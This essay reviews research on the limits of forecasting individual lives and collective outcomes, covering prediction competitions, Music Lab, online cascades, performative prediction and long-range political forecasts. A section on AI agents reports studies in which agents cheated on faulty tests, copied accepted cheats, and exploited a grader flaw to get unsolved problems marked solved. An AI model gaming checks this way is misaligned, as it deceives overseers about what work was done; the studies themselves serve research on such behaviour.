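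The teams also received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the outcomes for the other half. This made the task easier than real forecasting, because a forecaster does not yet know how anyone in the age group turned out.

The best holdout R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means 20% less squared error than predicting the average for everyone, which shrinks the typical error by only about 11% (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). The four-variable regression did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. Three of its variables described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine.

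The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two entries that differed most were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. All the teams also tended to fail on the same children, mostly those with unusually high or low grades. These shared failures suggest that the data lacked the information needed, because different methods should have failed on different children if poor technique had been the main problem.

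### Irreducible error and learning error

To find out what was missing, a group that included two organisers of the competition went back to 40 of the families and interviewed them. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, begin by splitting prediction error into two parts. Consider all the children who have the same value on every recorded variable. A model has to make the same prediction for all of them, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average outcome of that group. The error that remains with this best possible prediction is the irreducible error. Any further error, which arises because the model has not found the true group average, is the learning error. If X stands for the recorded variables, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the model's prediction, then

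E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²],

where E is an average over people and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is the irreducible error and the second is the learning error.

Suppose half the children with the same record later have a GPA of 3.5 and the other half 2.5. The best prediction for all of them is 3.0, which leaves an irreducible squared error of 0.5², or 0.25. A model that predicts 2.8 adds a learning error of 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.29. A better algorithm can remove the 0.04, but only new information that separates the two halves can reduce the 0.25.

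Lundberg and colleagues used the interviews to identify three sources of irreducible error. The first is events that happen after data collection ends. A boy they call Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term for which the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The best algorithm from the competition had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his average was 1.75. His mother then banned him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered.

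The second source is circumstances that existed during the study but nobody asked about. A girl called Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble, and grandparents who helped her get into a better school. Her average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. The third source is coarse measurement. At age nine, a girl called Hennessey answered a survey question about how close she felt to her mother. She chose "not very close", the lowest of the four answers. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

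These explanations are plausible, but they were made after the event. Another child might have moved to the basement and kept up his grades. To reduce the risk of finding what they expected, the researchers did not tell the lead interviewer the child's predicted or actual grades. The interviews still cannot show how much each source of error contributes to the total, and they did not reveal any short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

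Adding more people to a dataset reduces the learning error but not the irreducible error. Recording more variables about each person does reduce the irreducible error, but it can increase the learning error because fewer people then share any given record. Even if an expert could cut the competition's 12,942 variables to 1,000 and rule out everything except single effects and pairwise interactions, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from a training set of 2,121 children.

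### Which errors grow with lead time

Later events are the source of prediction error that grows with lead time, because each additional year between the last measurement and the outcome gives parents another year in which to fall ill, move or separate. A longer wait does not add unasked questions or imprecise answers, since the data were already complete when the wait began, but it can make them matter more. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* that small differences between people have more opportunity to widen over a longer period. An imprecise answer about a child's home would then act like an error in the starting state of a weather forecast.

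Later events would make a forecast less accurate even without any such widening. Suppose a person's position on some scale, such as income relative to others of the same age, has a correlation of 0.9 with their position a year later, and unforeseeable events account for the rest. Knowing this year's position exactly would then explain 81% (0.9²) of the variation next year, 28% (0.9¹²) after six years and 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰) after twenty. New events gradually outweigh the old information, and better measurement at the start cannot prevent this. Permanent characteristics slow the decline, because they are as informative after twenty years as after one.

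### Tests with better methods and more data

The competition's six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell and colleagues used the same families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from how often a teenager eats breakfast to household income. They spent hundreds of hours preparing more than 15,000 variables covering birth to age nine and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another, so that a model that did well by chance would not inflate the result.

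The median R² was 0.03. It was zero or below for 31% of the outcomes, so the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The highest value was 0.63, for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other. Physical traits such as height (0.62) and body mass index (0.59) came next, and household income reached 0.53. These outcomes change slowly or depend closely on their earlier values.

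The gains over a better baseline were smaller still. For each outcome, Cantrell and colleagues fitted a regression using only the variable most closely associated with it. The best model's median advantage over this baseline was 0.01 in R², and 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. The advantage was 0.29 for height, where the baseline used only the child's sex. When the researchers added height at age nine, the two-variable regression matched the best of the thousands of models.

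For the outcomes that both studies covered, the results were close to those of the winning entries in the 2017 competition, despite much more careful preparation of the data. This suggests that ordinary machine learning can extract little more from this survey. But the analysis included only 2,121 families, so some learning error must remain, and the study did not include language models or other recent methods.

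In a 2024 competition, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–2023, using data up to 2020. Some worked with a survey of 1,382 people that covered health, values, relationships and plans for children. A smaller group had access to government registers of everyone in that age range, almost six million people, with records on work, income, housing and family going back to about 1995. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*.

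They scored the predictions with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of predicted births that happened, and recall is the share of actual births that the model predicted. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A perfect model scores 1. Predicting many births to avoid missing any lowers precision, and predicting only the obvious cases lowers recall.

| | Registers | Survey |
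|---|---|---|
| Share of people who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Precision of the best model | 55% | 91% |
| Recall of the best model | 64% | 66% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 of predicting a birth for everyone | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| F1 of stated plans for children alone | Not recorded | 0.64 |
| Simulated ceiling for F1 | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

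The best models had F1 scores three times as high as a demographic model based on age, sex, existing children, partnership and education. This overstates their advantage, because F1 depends on the probability threshold for predicting a birth. Several teams adjusted this threshold to raise their score, while the demographic model used a fixed 50%, which few people reach. The F1 formula implies that predicting a birth for everyone would have scored higher than the demographic model. People's stated plans for children are a more informative baseline for the survey. Those plans alone gave a score of 0.64, which only 38% of the survey entries beat.

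The registers covered thousands of times as many people as the survey but did not produce better predictions. F1 scores tend to be higher when the event is more common, which favoured the survey because the event was more common in its sample. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, still no lower than the register model's. The register model also had a larger squared error on the same group of people. The registers recorded decades of facts about each person but not whether that person wanted a child.

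Training on more people soon stopped improving the predictions much. The best register model scored 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey, and 0.59 with about four million people. Nearly all of this improvement came within the first 100,000. Models trained on the survey likewise improved little beyond about 1,000 people. A transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) trained on sequences of life events and a language model trained on written versions of the registers both scored 0.57, slightly below the winning set of decision trees. Combining the best models did not improve predictions either. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

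*Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for a different outcome. It turned the records of 6.9 million people into short written biographies and predicted who would move to another municipality between 2013 and 2017. Averaged over movers and non-movers, a logistic regression on word counts was right in 73% of cases and the best neural network in 74%. Language models were better at ranking people by their chance of moving, but the models' accuracy stopped improving before the training set reached 500,000 people.

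The strongest contrary evidence comes from Germany. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 52,000 people and tested it on 13,000 others. From a person's history up to some point, the model predicted the type of the next event correctly in 61.6% of cases, compared with 58.2% for boosted decision trees. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0%. This large gain in timing suggests that what a language model has already learned about careers and families can partly make up for a small dataset.

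Part of the task is easier than it looks, however. The end of military service nearly always follows its start. The researchers entered a retirement at the legal age of 67 for people without an earlier pension record, so a model can predict that event correctly by learning the rule. The lead time is also just the time until the next event. When Liu and colleagues had the model predict the timing of a particular kind of event, it was off by 4.2 years on average. It predicts a single future for each person, with no reliable measure of uncertainty.

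None of these studies tested the strongest current AI models. Privacy rules often keep such records on secure computers, and Liu and colleagues used an open model that they could run themselves. A more capable model may do better, but only by reducing the learning error. Reducing the irreducible error would require information that the records do not contain.

### A simulated ceiling

Unusually, rough medical figures exist for some of the chance involved in births. Sivak and colleagues used these figures to estimate the highest score anyone could have reached. They simulated a population in which age, partnership and the wish for a child were the only causes a forecaster could know. Each partnered woman who wanted a child had a monthly probability of conceiving and a risk of losing the pregnancy. Some women who did not want a child had one because contraception failed. A model then predicted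 the simulated births from the three known causes, so all its errors came from the simulated chance.

Its F1 on the survey population was 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. Chance in reproduction alone would therefore prevent perfect prediction over three years, even if forecasters knew everyone's plans, but it does not explain most of the errors. To reach these scores without losing precision, the best survey model would have to raise its recall from 66% to between 83% and 99%.

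The simulation does not explain the rest of the gap. Missing data, weak methods, or chance in other parts of life, such as a separation or a lost job, could account for it. The simulated people never change their minds, and those who want a child start trying at once. The simulation therefore leaves out most of the later events that Lundberg and colleagues describe, and including them would lower the ceiling. But genetic or medical data might predict some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as random, which would raise the ceiling. The simulation also covers only one three-year window, so it does not show how the ceiling changes with lead time.

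### Whether anyone can establish a permanent limit

Sivak and Stulp (2026) suggest in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* that the modest results of the Dutch competition "may reflect the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes". Yan and Rahal (2025) dispute conclusions of this kind in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. They argue that any statement about irreducible error depends on the information the forecaster had. If someone measures a new variable, or measures an old one better, part of the error that looked irreducible disappears. Nobody can list everything that might one day be measurable, so nobody can know how much of today's error is truly random. They write that with future data, "life trajectories may be trivial to predict".

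The logical point is correct, and Lundberg and colleagues' definition already allows for it. They call the error irreducible for a given set of variables and add that a different set would change it. They disagree with Yan and Rahal about what to expect. Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be normal for outcomes predicted from long-running surveys, except when the lead time is very short, such as a day, or the outcome closely follows its own earlier values. Yan and Rahal think that new kinds of data could make outcomes more predictable, and worry that talk of unpredictability will discourage people from looking for such data.

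Even later events could in principle be predicted. Another girl in the interviews, Bella, began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A medical examination of her father when she was nine might have shown that he was at risk. But a forecaster would need similar data on everyone whose life could affect Bella's, and would have to predict how each of them would respond to events. Each step adds error. Yan and Rahal accept that the random part grows the further away the event is. They note, for example, that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now.

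No study can therefore prove that lives will remain unpredictable, and poor predictions from present data are weak evidence about what radically different data would allow. But the same argument gives no reason to think that the missing information can be obtained. Anyone who claims that an AI system can predict individual lives many years ahead still has to show it on people whose outcomes the system has not seen. So far, larger samples and newer methods have improved predictions only slightly, and the information that helped most in the Dutch competition came from asking people about their plans.

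### How accuracy falls with lead time

Most of these studies test only one lead time: six years for the American children, up to three for Dutch births and up to four for Swedish moves. Comparing them would not show how accuracy changes with lead time, because the outcomes, people and scores all differ. Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to decline as lead time grows but write that the rate still needs research.

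A few studies predict the same outcome at different lengths of time in advance. Most report the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Outcome | Shorter lead time | Longer lead time | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving school early, Finland (AUC) | 0.65 at about 3.5 years | 0.61 at about 6.5 years | 0.5 |
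| Diagnoses, Britain (average AUC) | 0.76 for the next diagnosis | 0.70 after 10 years | 0.5 |
| Simulated diagnoses that proved correct, Britain | 17% in the first year | Under 14% after 20 years | 12 to 13% |

The Finnish figures come from *Machine learning predicts upper secondary education dropout* (Psyridou, Prezja and colleagues, 2024), which used data on children followed since kindergarten to predict who would fail to finish upper secondary school on time. When the data stopped three years earlier, the model's already small advantage over guessing shrank by about a quarter. The model with the later data also had more test results, so the difference reflects both the age and the amount of the information.

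The British figures come from Delphi-2M, a transformer described in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung et al., 2025). It was trained on the health records of about 400,000 people and predicts more than 1,000 diseases. Its AUC is calculated among people of the same age and sex, so a model that used only age and sex would score 0.5. After ten years, Delphi-2M kept more than three quarters of its advantage over 0.5.

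The model did less well on a harder test, in which Shmatko and colleagues had it simulate each person's medical history from age 60 and counted how many of the simulated diagnoses were correct each year. In the first year, the share of correct diagnoses was four or five percentage points higher than for a baseline that used only age and sex, but after twenty years the difference was less than two points. Slow influences such as smoking and body weight can help rank people by risk many years ahead, but they are of little use in predicting which illness a person will get in a given year.

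*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* also reports that the AUC declines gradually from 0.68 at ten days as the period extends to 720 days. Each figure includes all complications up to that day, so the later figures also count the early cases, which may hide part of the decline. Both medical studies concern processes in the body that often develop over years. Social outcomes may follow a different pattern, and the Finnish study provides limited evidence about them because it covers only two lead times.

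Individual predictions can lose almost all their value over several decades while differences between groups remain. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, Breen and Seltzer (2026) linked the 1940 American census to the death records of 121,000 men who were born in 1910 and died between the ages of 64 and 95. Education, income, race, occupation and marital status at about age 30 together explained 1.3% of the variation in age at death. Yet men with a college degree lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling.

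These two results are compatible because lifespans vary so much within each group. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by three years in average lifespan, and lifespans within each have a standard deviation of eight years. Group membership then explains 1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 8²), or 3.4%, of the variance. A difference large enough to matter for public policy can be almost useless for predicting how long one man will live. Group averages are dependable as long as one person's outcome has little influence on another's, but they may not be when people imitate one another.

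## How imitation, feedback and forecasts themselves make collective outcomes unpredictable

When people copy one another, a chance event early on can spread instead of cancelling out. Suppose 1,000 people choose in turn between two equally good apps. If each tosses a coin, the first app ends up with half the users, give or take 1.6 percentage points. Now suppose each app starts with one user and every newcomer copies a randomly chosen existing user. The first app's final share is equally likely to be anything from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. It typically differs from one half by 29 percentage points, and adding more people does not reduce that difference.

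A forecast made after the first 100 choices does much better, with a typical error of no more than about five points, because chance decides the outcome early and later choices preserve it. A forecaster who has to commit before the launch has no basis for predicting that outcome. The atmosphere behaves differently, since information about its starting state becomes less useful as time passes.

### The Music Lab experiment

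We can't tell from sales records how much of a success was due to chance, because history runs only once. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book, as Salganik and Watts (2009) recall in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, but it may still have succeeded simply because it was what readers wanted. To find out, we would have to rerun history several times and see whether the book succeeded each time.

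For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In one group of about 1,400 people, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, with about 700 people each, they also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 14,341 participants in total, mostly young Americans. The first time, the site showed the songs in random order on a grid. The second time, with new participants, it listed them in a column with the most downloaded song at the top.

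The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its group. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song has every download. They measured unpredictability as the difference between a song's shares in two of the eight groups, averaged over all 28 pairs of groups and all 48 songs. For example, a song with 10% of downloads in one group and 2% in another has a difference of 8 percentage points. For comparison, they split the group without counts into random halves 1,000 times and measured the differences between the halves.

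In both experiments, results were more unequal in all eight groups that saw the counts than in the group that did not. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the increase in the Gini coefficient from the original data as 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second. Different songs also became hits in different groups, and these differences were larger in the second experiment, where the ranking made popularity more visible. Songs that did very well without counts seldom failed with them, and songs that did very badly seldom became hits, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

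The groups had the same songs and the same kind of visitors, so studying either could not have revealed which song would win in a particular group. Salganik, Dodds and Watts conclude that such limits hold "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". This is a slight overstatement, because a forecaster who knew exactly who would arrive, in what order and with what tastes could have done better. But nobody can know this before a launch, so no information available then could remove the error. Forecasting became easier once people had begun to choose. In the second experiment, the choices of the first 30 visitors had a correlation of 0.72 with the shares among everyone who came later. The correlation was only 0.32 in the first experiment, which did not give popular songs a better position on the screen.

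The early leaders' influence weakened over time. Hashemi and colleagues split the downloads in each group into an earlier and a later half, repeating a 2022 analysis by the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt. In 15 of the 16 groups, the later half was closer to the ranking of the group without counts. The app example, in which quality has no influence, therefore exaggerates the power of imitation. A third experiment by Salganik and Watts, with 2,930 mostly older participants, gave results similar to the first two. The researchers expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to the effect of other people's choices, but they did not test this.

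### A ceiling for online cascades

The Music Lab experiment showed that chance matters but did not measure how accurate the best possible forecast could be. Martin, Hofman and colleagues estimated this limit for Twitter in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016). They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites, and predicted how many retweets each would get. Their models could use only facts known when the tweet appeared, so they could not extrapolate from the first retweets. Extrapolating would have been easier, just as a film's total revenue is easier to forecast after its opening weekend.

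Facts about the content alone gave a holdout R² below 0.05. Adding simple facts about the poster, such as their number of followers, raised this to nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the poster's earlier tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with complete data. That one variable predicted almost as well as all the others combined. More than half of the variation remained unexplained, even though few social processes leave such detailed records.

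To find out how much of the rest was chance, the researchers simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. In each round, everyone who had just shared an item had a fixed probability of passing it on to each of their contacts. The researchers measured an item's appeal by its reproduction number R, the average number of people each sharer prompts to share. When all items had the same R, at a level typical of Twitter, predictions based on the exact R and the identity of the first poster reached an R² of 0.93. When R averaged 0.2 and varied between items by 15%, the best possible R² fell to 0.60.

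It may seem odd that differences in quality make success harder to predict, even for someone who knows the quality. The likely reason is that appealing items occasionally set off very large cascades, whose sizes vary enormously. A simpler model makes this clear. If every user is alike and each prompts a random number of others, following a Poisson distribution with mean R, then

average size = 1 ÷ (1 − R), standard deviation = √(R ÷ (1 − R)³).

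At R = 0.5, the average cascade reaches 2 people with a standard deviation of 2. At R = 0.9, it reaches 10 people with a standard deviation of 30, so a forecaster who knows R exactly still can't predict the size of one cascade well. Small errors in R can also cause large errors in the forecast. A forecaster who thinks R is 0.95 when it is 0.90 expects 20 people instead of 10. In the network simulation with an R of 0.3, raising the forecaster's error about R from 20% to 30% cut the forecast's R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

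The ceiling of 0.60 comes from a simplified model of Twitter, and a more realistic model could give a different figure. R² also depends heavily on a few giant cascades. The 2016 models used little information about content beyond its topic, source and earlier popularity, so a current language model given the linked article might predict better. Its accuracy would still be limited by the randomness that the simulation isolates, which remains even when the forecaster knows everything about the item.

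### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about people, unlike a forecast of rain, can change what they do. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their central idea is a forecast that remains correct after people have acted on it. Let θ stand for the settings of a forecasting model, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when people act on that model's forecasts, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on a case Z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

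θ* = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)}[ℓ(Z; θ)].

No other model would perform better than θ* in the conditions that θ* brings about. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. For a forecast of a single number, 60 is a fixed point if the result is 60 when everyone expects 60.

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) describes two artificial markets from laboratory experiments in which forecasts affect prices in opposite ways. In the first, as with shares or houses, people who expect a high price buy more and push the price up. In the second, as with crops, producers who expect a high price grow more and push the price down. Apart from a little random noise, the price depends on the average forecast f as follows.

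| | Self-fulfilling market | Self-defeating market |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 20/21 × (f + 3) | 20/21 × (123 − f) |
| Forecast that comes true exactly | 60 | 60 |
| Price if the average forecast is 70 | 69.5 | 50.5 |
| Next forecast, halfway between the last forecast and the price | 69.8 | 60.2 |

In the self-fulfilling market, a forecast 10 above the stable value misses the price by only 0.5, so forecasters get almost no sign of their error and it can persist for many rounds. In the self-defeating market, the same forecast misses by 19.5, and forecasters who move halfway towards the price almost reach the stable value in one step. When groups of six people played these games for 50 rounds and were paid for accuracy, prices stayed closer to 60 in the self-defeating market. Self-fulfilling markets often produce bubbles.

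A false belief can become true in the same way. *Leading the Herd astray*, a later Music Lab study with 12,207 participants, showed visitors an inverted ranking, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the best songs eventually recovered. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice (2026)* cites a case from finance: traders who used the Black-Scholes-Merton formula to price options moved market prices closer to the prices it predicted.

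Feedback of this kind also makes track records misleading. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Had they believed the opposite forecast, it might have survived, so either forecast could have been correct without any insight from the forecaster. *When Predictions Shape Reality (2026)* gives an example of the reverse, in which a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it. If the treatment works, the outcome forecast that the patient would fall ill counts as a mistake, although an effect forecast that treatment would lower the risk would have been right.

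Forecasting can still be possible when there is feedback. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data leads to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and small changes in the model have only small effects on people. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. They also assume that the same model produces the same reaction whenever it is introduced. This is reasonable for a bank's credit scores over a few months. Over twenty years, people learn, laws change and other forecasters enter, so forecasters must also predict the reaction.

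### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Some outcomes depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can scientifically predict what they will only come to know later, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full, with the grounds for accepting it, would already have made it. Popper argued that calculating machines cannot obtain their own future results ahead of time either.

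The argument is sound for the content of discoveries, but a forecaster can still estimate from past progress when a discovery will come, or predict matters that new knowledge will hardly affect. Popper himself accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, such as those economists make. An AI system that knew much more than people could also predict discoveries that would be new only to them, but it could not predict outcomes that depended on what it had yet to discover itself. The argument also gives no time scale, so it does not show whether forecasts about an AI product lose their value after one year or thirty.

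### What makes groups more predictable than persons

Averaging still helps where cases are separate. In an earlier Twitter study that Martin and colleagues discuss, the model explained only 34% of the variation in size between individual cascades, but average predicted and average actual sizes agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, consider this typical of systems with many interacting parts. Researchers can often work out the overall pattern of responses but not how strong the response to a single event will be.

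Limited time and money also keep totals steady. In the Music Lab, download counts had a large effect on which songs people downloaded but little effect on how many. In the first experiment, visitors who saw the counts downloaded 1.2 songs on average, and those who did not downloaded 1.1. In the second, the averages were 1.4 and 1.5. Similarly, a ministry's total spending on school software may be easy to predict from its budget even when nobody knows which product will win. Institutions such as laws, contracts and school calendars also keep behaviour stable while they last, but a forecaster then has to predict when someone will change them.

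Negative feedback pulls outcomes back towards a stable value because deviations prompt reactions that oppose them. For example, when a road becomes crowded, some drivers choose another. How well this works depends on how people react. In the self-defeating market above, if forecasters expect the last price to continue, the price jumps from 50.5 to 69.1 and back, and the swings shrink by only about 5% each round.

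### AI products and AI agents that copy one another

When many people use the same AI product, individual errors are less likely to cancel out and feedback becomes stronger. One doctor's mistake affects that doctor's patients, but a flaw in a model that thousands of doctors consult can affect all their patients in the same way. Forecasts also influence outcomes more when more people follow them. A navigation app can send a hundred users down an empty road without slowing traffic, but if half the drivers in a city get the same advice, the road fills up and the forecast that it would be clear turns out wrong.

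Imitation matters most where people or AI agents can see what others have chosen. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with 168,480 agents based on 13 language models. The agents chose among 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics of four and decided which to recommend. Separate groups of the same model gave almost identical results when they could not see earlier recommendations, but their results diverged when they could. Populations of the eight models that do not reason before answering were on average more than twice as unpredictable as the human groups. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, songs' later shares when the list was in order of popularity had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices, but only 0.12 with the songs' popularity when agents could not see counts.

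More capable models were less susceptible, and three of the five reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people in the popularity-ordered version. Current models are more capable, so they may herd less on such a simple task. But more capable models did not reliably show the later correction seen in people. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them.

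Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% of agents within three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

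Anyone who had tested one agent alone would have badly underestimated cheating in the teams. The networks' results also varied with the task and the model. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Copying does not always make outcomes unpredictable. If nearly every agent copies an accepted cheat, a forecaster who knows that one has appeared can confidently predict that nearly all the other agents will cheat too.

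The first appearance of a behavior is harder to foresee than its spread. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind report on 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. They had solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

Larger populations are not necessarily harder to forecast. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems (2025)* reports that AI agents playing a simple coordination game behave as a mathematical model predicts once the group exceeds a critical size. The model predicts which of several possible conventions the group will adopt, given its starting mix of choices. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies (2026)* tested groups of up to 500 agents and found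 that the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly with group size. A forecaster who knows the starting mix may therefore predict a large population well, but nobody has observed that mix before a product's release.

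## How fast accuracy falls in politics, conflict and the economy

Imitation, feedback and undiscovered knowledge explain why forecasts about societies fail, but only records of past forecasts can show whether that takes months or decades. The best-known record comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, whose Expert Political Judgment project began in the 1980s. Specialists gave probabilities for political and economic events, mostly one, three or five years ahead. For example, they estimated how likely a country's economic growth was to speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Tetlock fixed the possible answers in advance so he could compare the experts with random guessing, which is right a third of the time when there are three answers.

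The experts did better than random guessing but struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. They also had trouble beating base rates when predicting economic indicators and changes of leader or policy.

Their accuracy fell with lead time, and many readers concluded that forecasting beyond five years is futile. Tetlock encouraged this conclusion by writing, in a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, that expert accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". But accuracy that declines toward chance may still be well above it. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence in 2019 for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, found that accuracy differed less than he had assumed between short-term forecasts (one to two years) and long-term ones (mostly three to five). When Tetlock published his results in 2005, only a few ten-year forecasts had come due, and no 25-year ones. The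 project therefore had no data that bore directly on whether longer-range forecasting is futile, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

### Forecasts over 25 years

That paper reports the missing results, which became available in 2022. Tetlock had asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. He counted forecasters as experts if they had worked or published on the subject, and the rest were highly educated generalists.

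| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New nuclear powers:** share of cases that occurred | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Brier score of the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Brier score of experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Brier score of generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| **Border changes and secessions:** share of cases that occurred | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Brier score of the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
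| Brier score of experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Brier score of generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The forecasters' Brier scores worsened by about 0.002 per year of lead time for nuclear proliferation and 0.005 for borders. The baseline's error also rose, by about 0.004 a year in both domains, because more countries change status in 25 years than in five and the base rate is therefore higher at longer lead times. The forecasters' scores alone therefore do not measure how fast their skill disappears.

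Dividing the experts' scores by the baseline's changes the result. For borders, their skill was about a third at five and ten years but only about 12% at 25. For nuclear proliferation, they showed no skill at five years, but that result depends on a single event, Pakistan's tests in 1998. Their skill was about two thirds at ten years and still about half at 25.

Expertise helped only with forecasts of nuclear proliferation. For countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, the experts had put the chance at 72% on average, and the generalists at 52%. For countries that did not, the averages were 9% and 13%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is better understood than the politics of changing borders. They also think that asking a few questions might reproduce the experts' judgment, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether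 it believes its existence is under threat.

The base-rate forecast was an unfairly strong baseline because it used the actual frequencies, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997. But it was also weak, because it gave Sweden the same probability as Pakistan. A sceptic can object that any attentive newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts still beat the generalists when the comparison covered only the countries that went nuclear, when it also included Iran, and when it also included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. The wider comparisons are more convincing, because a test restricted to events that happened rewards anyone who gives high probabilities.

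The evidence remains limited. Only four experts made the proliferation forecasts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round very small probabilities down, so 65% of answers were zero. The five cases of proliferation in the 25-year results came from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both surveys. The statistical tests also treated forecasts for the same country at 5, 10 and 25 years as separate cases, which makes the sample look larger than it was.

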